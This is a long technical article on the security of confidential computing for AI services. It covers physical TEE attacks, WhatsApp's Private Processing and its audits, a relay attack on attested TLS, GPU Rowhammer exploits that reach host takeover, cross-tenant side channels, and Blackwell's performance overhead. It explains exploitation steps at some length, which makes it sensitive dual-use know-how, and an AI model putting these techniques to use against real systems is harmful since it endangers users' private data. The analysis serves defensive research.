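AMD has also been flexible about the boundary of its threat model. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it declined to address another attack by people with access to the motherboard because the attack was out of scope. Yet in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it announced fixes for a physical attack on the Secure Processor that it also considered out of scope. The threat model evidently sets the minimum that AMD will fix. Its decision to fix other attacks probably depends on whether a firmware update would work, and a firmware update can't fix TEE.fail.

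The makers' position therefore accurately describes the product, but it is a much weaker answer to a customer who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator. That customer still has to trust the operator to keep anyone with an interposer, including the operator's own staff, away from the memory.

### What a guarded data centre adds

Large cloud providers do make physical attacks difficult. The Ritual employee's essay describes armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, and says Amazon and Microsoft have comparable sites. An attacker would have to get an interposer past these controls, fit it to a running system and retrieve the results without a colleague noticing. These controls are substantial protection for a customer mainly worried about outside hackers.

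It does less against people who are allowed in. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians and contractors with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by law enforcement. Compelled access might not require an interposer. The Ritual employee suggests that a government could use secret legal orders to obtain the operator's cooperation and the CPU maker's signing keys, but calls the part about the keys speculative. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential VMs, is sceptical of trying to remove the host from the trusted parties altogether. The essay quotes Glaze arguing that the technology is meant to make compelled disclosure technically too expensive.

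Physical security at the data centre also doesn't protect a customer whose data is sent elsewhere. An attacker can buy a server, extract its provisioning key at home and forge attestation reports that appear to come from a protected machine. An intruder who controls a cloud's network could then redirect customers to that server without entering the data centre. An ordinary attestation report identifies the machine and what it has loaded, but not where it is.

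When the essay appeared, Google published the start-up firmware for its confidential VMs but did not sign a statement that a particular TDX or SEV-SNP processor was in one of its data centres. The author could therefore run the same firmware on a machine in a basement, and its TDX report would look just like one from Google. Azure provided a certificate showing that a VM ran in Azure, but the underlying hardware report contained a measurement of Microsoft's own software layer instead of the customer's operating system.

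Several schemes try to add the missing information by having somebody vouch for individual processors.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors covered |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX |
| Proof of Cloud | A group of organisations with a shared registry | Processors whose location the group has verified |
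| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | Intel, AMD and Arm |

In TEE Anchor, which Sakurai has built as a prototype, the organisation signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The customer checks that the identifier in the attestation report appears on a certificate from an organisation they trust. An attacker who has stolen a provisioning key from a server at home can forge a report, but the maker's certificate ties that key to the home server's identifier. The forged report must carry that identifier, and the trusted organisation has never signed a certificate for it. The check adds about five milliseconds on Intel processors.

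This would also block the relayed GPU report in the TEE.fail experiment. If the CPU report really comes from a confidential VM in a known data centre, the customer can trust the software there to check which GPU it is using. The other schemes should offer similar protection if the customer insists on an approved machine.

Location checks all depend on the physical security of the organisation that vouches for the server, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach its machines. A dishonest operator could put an interposer in an approved server, and the certificate would still match. A location check would not stop Mior either, because the attacker runs Mior on the approved server. To defend against it, customers need the corrected AMD firmware and a verifier that refuses older versions.

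## WhatsApp's Private Processing: checking a remote AI service

A company that rents a GPU server can run its own verifier before it sends anything, but most people use AI through an app, which has to check the server for them. Meta's Private Processing does this for WhatsApp. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers cannot read them. But some AI features, such as summarising a long group chat, need more computing power than a phone has, so the messages have to go to a server that can decrypt them.

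Meta announced the system in April 2025 in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp*. The white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) gives the details. Meta says it aims to let people use the service without making their messages available to Meta, WhatsApp or anyone else.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an unread group chat. According to Meta, the request takes this route:

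1. The phone gets an anonymous credential from Meta. It proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without showing whose.
2. The phone encrypts the request for Meta's gateway and sends it through a relay run by Fastly, a content-delivery company. Fastly can see the phone's internet address but not the request, and removes the address before passing the request on.
3. The gateway decrypts this outer layer, checks the credential and picks a confidential VM on an AMD server.
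4. The phone and the VM set up a second encrypted connection inside the first. The VM sends an attestation report during the set-up, and the phone disconnects if the report fails its checks.
5. The phone sends the messages. The VM forwards them, over similar attested connections, to other confidential VMs that run the AI models on H100 GPUs.
6. The summary returns encrypted, and the VMs keep no messages after the session.

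Because routing is anonymous, an attacker who compromised one server could read whatever arrived there but could not easily steer a particular journalist's messages to it. For some features, later traffic goes straight to the chosen VM and may reveal the user's IP address to Meta. In those cases, Meta relies on random server selection and strict retry limits to make such targeting difficult.

Some data leaves the protected system on purpose. When the model uses web search, it sends a query in plaintext to Meta, which passes it to a search provider. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries. Users can see the queries and turn web search off.

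### What the phone checks

In Private Processing, the confidential VM signs its own certificate and includes an attestation report in it, whereas an ordinary website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority. For each connection, the VM generates a new key pair and asks AMD's Secure Processor for a signed report containing a hash of the new public key and a hash of a bundle of evidence that includes a random number from the phone.

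The phone then checks that:

- the signature on the report traces back to AMD, and the processor's firmware is no older than a minimum version built into the app;
- the random number and the public key match those of the current connection;
- Cloudflare, an internet-services company that keeps a public log for Meta, has signed the hash of the VM's software.

When the confidential VM starts, it checks the GPU and shuts down if the GPU fails the check. The phone does not check the GPU itself, and its only evidence about the GPU is that the VM's approved software includes this check. A WhatsApp user therefore depends on NVIDIA's firmware even though none of the checks that Meta lists for the phone involves an NVIDIA signature.

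### A public log of software hashes

Before Meta deploys a new version of the VM's software, it archives a copy for researchers and sends its hash to Cloudflare. Cloudflare signs the hash together with a timestamp and a number, called an epoch, that increases with each entry. The app rejects any server whose software lacks a valid Cloudflare signature, so Meta cannot secretly run a special version for one user.

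The log lets people discover a malicious version but does not block it. A version that leaked messages would pass the phone's check until somebody examined it and reported the problem. Meta may also hold back a version for around 90 days if it contains security fixes that a supplier has not yet announced. Once Meta knows of a bad version, it can add that version to a revocation list, which it publishes every three hours.

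Researchers cannot read everything in the log. Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers but keeps the AI models and system prompts private, and logs only their hashes. Meta says the private items contain no code, but a malicious system prompt could presumably tell the model to put pieces of a user's messages into web searches. The limits on queries would restrict such a leak, and the user might notice the odd searches.

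The log also depends on Cloudflare's honesty. Suppose one researcher downloads the entry for epoch 500, and Cloudflare later gives a second researcher a different entry for the same epoch. They would discover this only by comparing that particular entry. Trail of Bits, a security company that audited the system, suggested linking the entries. If *T*ₓ is the entry for epoch *x*, the log would publish

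*D*ₓ = H(*D*ₓ₋₁ ‖ *T*ₓ)

Each value *D*ₓ then depends on every earlier entry, so two researchers with the same latest value know they have the same history. Meta did not adopt the suggestion at the time. It replied that an attack would require two separate companies to cooperate, and promised cryptographic verification in a later version. Meta's October 2026 white paper still describes "a simple log maintained by a third party".

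### Two audits

Six Trail of Bits consultants examined Private Processing in February 2025, before its launch, with full access to the source code. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 findings, eight of high severity. Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four, and the remaining eight were of low or informational severity. The table shows six of the high-severity findings.

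| Weakness | What somebody inside Meta could have done | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| The VM did not check the GPU's attestation | Substituted a device that recorded the data | Added the check |
| The measurement left out some start-up settings | Made the VM load malicious code | Restricted the settings to safe values |
| The measurement left out tables describing the hardware | Defined fake devices that could read the VM's memory | Added the tables to the measurement |
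| The phone trusted the firmware version in the report | Passed off old, vulnerable firmware as new | Compared the version with AMD's certificate |
| The report had no random number from the phone | Reused a stolen key and its report indefinitely | Added the number |
| The phone accepted any suitable AMD processor | Used a processor with extracted keys | Logged the identity of each authorised processor (partial fix) |

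The first weakness would have made much of the H100's protection useless. Meta had turned on the GPU's confidential mode but never requested an attestation report from it. Hess and colleagues describe how, even with no flaw in NVIDIA's firmware, an engineer could have installed a device that posed as a protected GPU, logged the data and passed the work to a real GPU in normal mode.

NCC Group, another security company, spent 115 person-days on a review. It made 21 findings, and Meta fixed 16 of them, according to *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025). One finding concerned the key that phones use to encrypt requests for Meta's gateway. Meta had been supplying this key itself, so it could have given a chosen user a unique key and recognised that person's requests. Fastly now distributes the key.

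Neither company reviewed AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Meta's guarantees depend mainly on both makers' technologies, which are recent and "have imperfect track records". They considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log identified each processor. Two months later, the TEE.fail researchers extracted signing keys from a confidential VM on an AMD processor. Meta logs its processors' identities, but outsiders cannot confirm that a listed processor is in a Meta data centre or that nobody has tampered with it.

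Hess and colleagues also could not rule out a leak through the tokeniser, the program that splits messages into short pieces for the model. It reads different memory locations for different text, and a hostile host can observe some of those reads. The auditors did not try the attack, and Meta left the issue unresolved.

Outsiders also cannot rebuild the VM software from public source code and compare hashes. Meta has published more of the source since the audit began, but researchers still have to analyse compiled programs to be sure what a server runs.

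### A genuine report on the wrong connection

The random number that Meta added proves that a genuine VM produced the report for this request, but not that the phone's connection ends at that VM. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, showed that an attacker could exploit this gap. They presented the problem in January 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the TLS standard. The press covered it in July, for example in SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

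The attacker needs to be able to intercept the connection and must have the private key that the VM uses for it. Against a design like Meta's, the attack would go roughly like this:

1. The phone sends a random number *n* and its Diffie–Hellman value *gᵃ*, which the attacker intercepts.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to a genuine confidential VM and sends it the same *n*.
3. The VM returns a genuine report containing *n* and the hash of its public key.
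4. The attacker forwards the report to the phone with a different Diffie–Hellman value, *gᶜ*, and signs the exchange with the VM's stolen private key.
5. The phone finds that every check passes. It encrypts the messages with a key based on *gᵃᶜ*, which the attacker can also compute.

The report here is genuine and current, so the attacker does not need a key that can forge reports, as in TEE.fail.

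*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists seven ways of binding a report to a connection. The researchers tested them with ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none prevented a relay. The last column below gives the general reason each one fails.

| What the report is bound to | Used by | How the attacker gets past it |
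|---|---|---|
| Random number from the TLS handshake | | Forwards it |
| Separate random number for attestation | | Forwards it |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the phone's first message | | Forwards the message |
| Server's public key | | Uses the stolen private key |
| Attestation number and early exporter | | Forwards both |
| Attestation number and public key | Meta, Cocos AI, Contrast | Forwards the number and uses the stolen key |
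| All three of the attestation number, early exporter and public key | An IETF draft | Forwards the first two and uses the stolen key |

None of these values includes a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. TLS does create such a secret, but too late to put it in the report. In slides for a security symposium, Sardar (2026) gives the derivation of the key that protects the user's data, which in simplified form is

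*k* = *f*(*gᵃᵇ*, *L*)

where *gᵃᵇ* is the Diffie–Hellman secret and *L* is the record of the handshake. The server's certificate is part of *L*, and the report is inside the certificate. The server would therefore have to know *k* before it could finish the report, and finish the report before it could compute *k*.

The remedy is to request the report after the handshake and include in it a value derived from the finished connection's secrets. The attacker then has one connection to the phone, based on *gᵃᶜ*, and another to the VM, based on *gᵇᶜ*. The VM's report contains a value from the second connection, which does not match the value from the first, so the phone's check fails. The phone can also repeat this check during a long session. The check would not stop an attacker who controls the VM's software or can forge reports.

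### How serious the flaw is for WhatsApp

In Private Processing, the attacker would most likely be someone inside Meta. An outsider who intercepts traffic between the phone and Fastly sees only data encrypted for Meta's gateway. Meta's systems choose the server and carry the connection to it, so an insider who controls those systems is in the position the attack requires.

Getting the private key is harder. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* says that an attacker needs physical access or an advanced attack that infers secrets from the processor's behaviour. In slides from July 2026, Sardar (2026) adds that the key might leak through a software bug, or that somebody other than the VM might have supplied it. Meta's VMs generate a new key for each connection, so an attacker would have to extract the current key before the phone timed out.

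TEE.fail suggests one way to do this, because its interposer recovered the same type of signing key from a single signature. An insider could let the genuine VM sign its side of the exchange, record the memory traffic, calculate the key and then reply to the user's phone. Nobody has reported trying this against Private Processing, and the time limit could defeat it. Someone who can extract keys from a VM that quickly may also have easier ways to read the messages inside it.

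The researchers proved that the protocol fails once the key has leaked. They did not show that anyone can get the key from Meta's servers, and they say they took no real data from any system.

### The affected products and their makers' replies

CVE-2026-33697, published on 26 March 2026, covers only Cocos AI, a platform for confidential AI computing. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD and Intel processors. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) says there was no complete workaround. Keeping the processor's firmware up to date reduces the risk by making the key harder to extract.

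Sardar and colleagues give the responses up to September 2026:

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published a security notice in March and two more in August |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Published a notice on 29 July |
| Privasys | Published notices on 3 September and moved to attestation after the handshake the next day |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's implementation | Archived on 22 July |
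| Meta's Private Processing | No notice listed |

According to Sardar and colleagues, Meta's service and Contrast were still vulnerable in September. Meta does not appear to have replied publicly. In the design described in its October white paper, the attestation report is still in the handshake certificate. The paper lists theft of a VM's private key as a threat and the phone's random number as the defence. That number stops an attacker from reusing an old report but not from relaying a new one.

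Trail of Bits did not report the relay attack in its audit. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) recommends tying attestation to a value derived from the whole handshake and points to an IETF draft that does so. The auditors mainly read code and configuration, whereas Sardar's team modelled the protocol. Meta could have implemented the auditors' fix perfectly and still been vulnerable to the relay attack.

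Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with the 5.9 for AMD's Fabricked flaw and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for that, because TEE.fail has no score in their table even though it can expose the keys that a relay requires.

An IETF working group called SEAT is writing a standard for attestation over TLS. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July 2026. A successor keeps the attestation report in the handshake and adds a second check afterwards. Sardar's group accepts that the second check may prevent relay attacks, but argues that it makes the first an unnecessary complication. The group's own draft urges developers to switch to attestation after the handshake, but it is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed. The underlying research has passed peer review for ESORICS,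 a European security conference.

### What Apple's Private Cloud Compute changes

Apple's Private Cloud Compute processes AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It differs from Private Processing in how researchers can inspect the software and in who makes the chips.

Apple publishes its server software for inspection. In late 2024 it also released a Virtual Research Environment, which lets outside researchers test the software themselves (The Hacker News, *WhatsApp Launches Private Processing*, 2025). This helps users who cannot analyse the software, because someone independent of Apple may find a flaw or a back door. But a researcher who runs the software on their own computer learns little about the hardware in Apple's data centre. Meta is moving in the same direction, and Hui's 2026 conference talk on running Private Processing listed a Virtual Research Environment among its topics.

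Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to run on its own chips, so users do not have to trust NVIDIA's closed firmware. Apple's engineers can examine the firmware their servers use, whereas Meta's engineers can examine an H100's firmware only if NVIDIA lets them.

The drawback is that Apple makes the chip, signs its firmware and operates the server, so it could approve harmful firmware and make its servers appear genuine without another company's help. Meta cannot sign a false attestation report with AMD's keys, so it would need AMD's help or a successful attack. An iPhone owner already trusts Apple with the phone that holds the messages, so Apple's control of the server may add little risk for them. Meta's arrangement has an advantage for somebody worried that a government could compel the operator, because the government might also have to compel AMD.

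## Several customers on one machine: GPU memory faults and Blackwell's shared switches

The attackers discussed so far usually control the server, work for the company that runs it, or made its chips. Another customer renting time on the same GPU has far less access, and may only be able to run ordinary programs on it. Between July 2025 and August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed in three papers that such programs can corrupt other customers' models, read their data and take over the host. The attacks worked on workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. The H100 uses HBM instead, and none of the three papers reports changing a bit in HBM.

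### Rowhammer on a GPU

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so GDDR6 memory refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds. Reading a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program reads one row often enough between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write.

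Researchers have exploited Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on an NVIDIA GPU's memory. The attack caused eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. On a GPU that several users share by taking turns, one user could damage another's model this way.

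Eight flips may sound harmless in 48 GB of memory, but a single one cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to SecurityWeek. Neural networks usually tolerate small errors in their weights. A flip can cause a very large error, however, because of how computers store fractions. In a common 16-bit format, the size of a weight is

2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

where *e* is a five-bit exponent and *m* a ten-bit fraction. Changing the highest bit of *e* from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and swamps the other values in its part of the network. The model's file on disk is unaffected, so checking the file again would reveal nothing.

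NVIDIA confirmed the findings in a July 2025 advisory and pointed customers to error-correcting memory (ECC), according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* (2025).

### From a flipped bit to control of the host

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) attacked page tables instead of weights. A page table maps the addresses a program uses to physical memory locations, which keeps each program to its own data. NVIDIA's GPUs store these tables in GPU memory, where Rowhammer can alter them. The team flipped a bit in a page table entry belonging to its own program, so that the entry pointed to another page table. The program could then rewrite that table and reach all of the GPU's memory.

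Finding a usable weak cell in the A6000 took about three hours, and the attack then took 17 seconds on average. The researchers read secret keys from another program using NVIDIA's encryption library and copied a language model's weights. They also changed one branch in the code of NVIDIA's matrix library, which reduced the accuracy of models using it from as much as 80% to zero. This change would be harder to trace than GPUHammer's damage because every weight in the model is still correct.

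Controlling the GPU also let them attack the host. The IOMMU is supposed to prevent this by limiting which parts of main memory a device can reach. Two other teams took over a host with GPU Rowhammer in 2026, but only with the IOMMU off, whereas GPUBreach worked with it on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of the driver's memory, because the GPU leaves messages for the driver there. The driver runs with the operating system's full privileges, and the researchers found dozens of places where it used values from the GPU without checking them. They wrote false messages that made the driver corrupt its own memory, which gave them administrator rights.

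The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. The researchers recommend that the driver treat everything it receives from the GPU as untrusted, which would block this route to the host even if bits in the GPU's memory still flip.

GPUBreach required ECC to be off. The researchers found two cloud providers that rented out vulnerable types of card with ECC off by default, probably because it takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow these cards by up to 10%. At that point, turning ECC on was a good defence for a customer or operator who could accept the lost memory and possible slowdown.

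### How GPUThor got past error correction

ECC stores extra check bits with the data. The usual scheme chooses them so that any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits. What happens after an error depends on the number of flips:

- After one flip, the stored pattern is one step from the original and at least three from any other valid pattern, so the GPU can repair it.
- After two, it may be equally close to several valid patterns. The GPU detects the error but cannot tell which pattern to restore.
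- After three, it may be one step from a wrong pattern. The GPU then flips a fourth bit to "repair" the data and counts the error as corrected.

The first GPU attacks flipped so few bits that two or three flips almost never fell close enough together. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame this limit. On the four cards tested, a cell needed at least 12,300 to 15,800 activations of a neighbouring row before it flipped. GPUHammer's method managed roughly 17,000 between refreshes, barely enough for the weakest cells. GPUThor reached up to 110,000 by concentrating its accesses on the rows next to the target.

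GPUThor caused far more bit flips than earlier attacks. GPUHammer had caused about 16 per gigabyte on the A6000, and the best attack before GPUThor had caused 758. The table shows GPUThor's results with ECC off and the total time each method took, from the first search for weak cells to taking control of the GPU's memory by corrupting its page tables.

| Card | GPUThor's flips per GB | Time with GPUHammer's method | Time with GPUThor |
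|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

The researchers then turned on ECC for the A6000. Across four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one triple bit flip that it silently "corrected" into wrong data. After four days of preparation, they could take control of the GPU's memory in under two minutes. With the silent error, they could then take over the host, even with the IOMMU on.

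The detected errors were also exploitable because the driver reacts slowly. The GPU kept running programs for about 10 milliseconds after an error, and the attack needed less than 1 millisecond. This version of the attack worked only with the IOMMU off.

The GPUThor paper demonstrates the attack with ECC on against only one of the four cards, and the version that also gets past the IOMMU depends on a single triple flip. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the team took over the host with ECC on for all four, which the paper does not support. The other three cards were in a cloud whose provider did not let the researchers turn ECC on. Those cards would probably be vulnerable too, because all three had double flips with ECC off and the A5000 also had triple flips.

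A much less skilled attacker could still disrupt a victim's work. Each uncorrectable error on these cards stops every program and forces a reset. The measured rate was about one error an hour, and restarting a cloud server takes around 20 minutes, so a victim would lose more than five hours a day. An attacker could also use up the card's spare rows. After 18 hours, the A6000 met NVIDIA's conditions for a warranty replacement.

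The team informed NVIDIA on 29 April 2026. According to The Next Web, the company issued a security notice on 21 August, four days before the paper came out. NVIDIA had been recommending ECC against this kind of attack for the past year, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*. ECC is still worth having, since it turned an attack that took about a minute into one that required days of preparation. An operator can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although Lin and colleagues found that the card's counter largely stops after a few thousand.

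### What is known about HBM and confidential mode

*GPUHammer* reports no flips on an A100 with HBM2e, and GPUThor's stronger method caused none on the HBM cards its team tried. These results are encouraging but don't show that HBM is immune, because GPUHammer also failed on a laptop GPU with GDDR6, the same type of memory as the vulnerable A6000. *GPUBreach* describes an NVIDIA notice suggesting that Rowhammer may affect several generations of GPUs, including Hopper and Blackwell.

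Newer HBM has error correction inside the memory chips as well. That should make attacks harder, but researchers have defeated similar correction in DDR5.

None of the three papers tested confidential mode, and *GPUBreach* lists its effect on the attack as unknown. The mode probably helps by limiting who can attack. A Rowhammer attacker has to run programs on the GPU, and in the simplest arrangement a single confidential VM has the whole GPU to itself. The attack would then have to come from a malicious program inside the customer's own VM, which confidential computing treats as trusted.

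Confidential computing mode would do little to prevent Rowhammer bit flips. The H100's firewall blocks forbidden reads and writes, but Rowhammer works through permitted reads of the attacker's own data. Attestation would not reveal the damage either, because a flipped weight or page-table entry leaves the measured firmware unchanged.

*GPUBreach* also describes a possible driver weakness that does not depend on flipped bits. In confidential mode, the driver's messages pass through memory that the host can write to, and a driver that trusts the unprotected parts too readily could endanger the customer's VM. The paper does not test whether a hostile host could exploit this.

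### Leaks between separated customers

Customers who can't change one another's data may still be able to learn about it. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) splits a GPU into partitions with separate processing units and memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) describes two leaks between such partitions on the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with an NVIDIA CPU.

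The GH200 counts how often the GPU reads each region of the CPU's memory. When a count reaches 256, the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory. All the partitions share a limited pool of counters. If a neighbour's activity pushes out one of the spy's counters, the spy's data fails to move when it should, so the spy learns that the neighbour was active. The second leak comes from the driver, which the partitions also share. When the driver is busy with a neighbour's request, the spy's data takes longer to move.

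The researchers used these delays to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained their classifier on one provider's machines and used it on another's. For one small model answering a single prompt at a time, they estimated the combined length of prompt and answer to within about five tokens (short pieces of text) on average.

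They also built covert channels, in which a malicious program inside the victim's partition deliberately sends data out. Such a program might have access to a secret key but not to the network. The faster channel sent 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate, fast enough to leak a 256-bit key in about 0.03 seconds.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The first reason is fair for guesses about models and lengths, but not for a channel that can carry a key. The second does not rule out the attack, which uses shared counters and a shared driver and doesn't need the victim and spy to share NVLink. The researchers tested containers, which share the host's driver. They did not test confidential VMs, which each have their own driver and so might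 not have that leak.

Even separate GPUs can share a memory controller, and the timing channel that Song and colleagues described in November 2026 relied on this. Traffic from the victim's GPU at 4 GB per second was easy to detect when it was spread across a large area of memory, but hard to detect when the GPU kept reusing a small area.

The cause seems to be the IOMMU. It looks up each new page in tables in main memory, and these lookups compete with the attacker's own reads. The signal disappeared when the researchers turned the IOMMU off. An operator would be unwise to do the same, because the IOMMU also blocks most of the routes from a hijacked GPU to the host.

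A better defence is to place customers on different memory controllers. A neighbour on the same controller slowed the attacker's reads by hundreds of nanoseconds, while one on a different controller slowed them by less than a nanosecond. The channel is also slow, carrying 20 bits a second between two cooperating programs, so a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds to send. The researchers had not yet reported the problem to the manufacturers when they wrote their paper.

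### Confidential mode on several GPUs

Large models often need more memory than one GPU has, so customers spread them over several. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, through switch chips called NVSwitches. Anyone who could read that traffic might learn a lot about the model and the prompts, so confidential mode has to protect it. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) compares three arrangements.

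| Arrangement | What one customer gets | Who else uses the switches |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | One GPU, with no NVLink connection | Not applicable |
| Protected PCIe, on Hopper | The whole group of connected GPUs | Nobody |
| Partitions, on Blackwell | One, two, four or eight GPUs | Possibly other customers |

Protected PCIe gets its security from giving one customer every GPU attached to the switches, so no other customer's GPU is there to receive the traffic. A customer who needs two GPUs therefore has to rent the whole group, which wastes the rest.

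Blackwell avoids this by encrypting NVLink traffic, so that several customers can use the switches at once. Yin and Wang work at Phala Network, whose dstack toolkit the TEE.fail researchers had used in their attack on AI applications. They tested partitions on a server with eight B300 GPUs. Two customers with two GPUs each could run at the same time, and each saw only their own pair. Within a pair, data moved at 510 GB per second. Yin and Wang also started VMs with four GPUs but did not run workloads on them, and a software fault prevented a full test with eight.

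The server offered 15 fixed partitions: one of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two and eight of one. A customer who wants three GPUs has to take four. If the partitions of four are the two halves of the server, one small customer in each half would prevent a third customer from renting four GPUs.

### Switch settings that customers cannot verify

Before a customer's VM starts, a program on the host called the Fabric Manager sets up the partition and programs the routing tables that determine where the switches send traffic. The customer can check the CPU's attestation report, each GPU's report and mode, and whether the connections appear healthy. Yin and Wang reported in June 2026 that the customer cannot check which Fabric Manager program ran, how the operator configured it, or what the routing tables contain.

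Yin and Wang do not say what a hostile host could do with this. It could certainly break the connections or slow them down, but the threat model excludes such attacks. It might also send a customer's traffic to a GPU outside the partition. If the encryption works and only the customer's GPUs have the keys, that GPU would receive unreadable data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the traffic as also protected against alteration, so the host should not be able to change results in transit.

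The host could probably still learn how much data the GPUs exchange and when. Traffic between GPUs grows with the amount of text a model processes, so its volume might reveal roughly how long a prompt is. This would resemble the metadata leaks that outside researchers found on the H100.

The more serious possibility depends on how the GPUs obtain their link keys, which neither Blackwell study explains. If the GPUs rely on the Fabric Manager to identify the other GPUs in the partition, a hostile host might add one of its own, which would then receive a key. If the GPUs check one another's identities directly, the host would gain much less from false routing. A customer cannot tell which method the GPUs use from attestation reports, which show that each GPU is genuine but not which GPUs are connected to it.

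Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and running the Fabric Manager in a separate VM that customers can attest. Until these changes are made, a cautious customer can rent all eight GPUs, so that no other customer's GPU is on the same switches, or use a single GPU if the model fits on it. Both options give up much of what Blackwell's partitions were meant to offer.

### What confidential mode costs

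Operators left ECC off on some cards to avoid losing 10% of their speed, so how much confidential mode slows a GPU is likely to affect how many people use it. Two studies measured this slowdown on Blackwell in 2026. Yin and Wang used B300s. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, posted in August by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, covers a server with eight B200s. Both servers had Intel processors with TDX.

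| GPUs | Model and task | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), writing long answers | About 3% slower |
| Four B200s | The same | 1.5% slower |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, on unmodified SGLang software | 34–39% slower |
| Eight B200s | Training a model with 41 billion weights, in 16-bit arithmetic | Each step takes 13% longer |
| B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, with a light flow of requests | 1% slower |
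| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, writing answers | 13% slower |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, writing answers | 25% slower |
| B300 | Qwen2.5-3B, reloading a saved conversation | 131% longer wait for the first token |

Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences are more reliable, and they show that no single percentage describes the overhead.

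The GPU's own calculations are almost unaffected. On the B300, a large matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Delays occur when data or commands move between the confidential VM and the GPU, because they must pass through the encrypted staging buffer. In one connection to the program, copying data to the B300 slowed from 55 to 11 GB per second.

### Why frequent transfers are so expensive

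Much of the cost is a fixed charge for each crossing, however little data it carries. Asad and Grunseid show how this adds up. They had Qwen3.5-9B write eight answers at once on a B200. Normally it produced 1,772 tokens a second, so adding one token to all eight answers took

8 / 1,772 s = 4.51 ms

In confidential mode the rate fell to 1,179 tokens a second, or 6.79 ms per step. The software sends about 185 pieces of work to the GPU in each step, and each takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Together these delays add 2.2 ms, which is almost exactly the increase in step time.

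This suggests that software should send fewer, larger pieces of work. In a test program, bundling a whole step into one submission reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. A real language model is harder to bundle completely, but with patched software and full bundling where possible, a model with 72 billion weights ran on one B200 at nearly its normal speed in most tests.

Yin and Wang found a related problem with small copies on the B300. A common operation that reserves some memory and copies a little data to the GPU took 32 microseconds normally and 1,389 microseconds in confidential mode. The slowdown accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds that confidential mode added to their test program.

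The popular serving program vLLM normally copies one step's results back while it prepares the next. In confidential mode, this overlap makes it slower, because the copies have to wait for one another and attempting to run them together wastes time. With Qwen3.6-27B, turning the overlap off raised the speed from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 outside confidential mode. Moving the wait to a separate thread helped further when the server was busy. Yin and Wang write in their summary that this recovered up to 92% of the loss, but their table shows that it recovered about half and reached 92% of normal speed.

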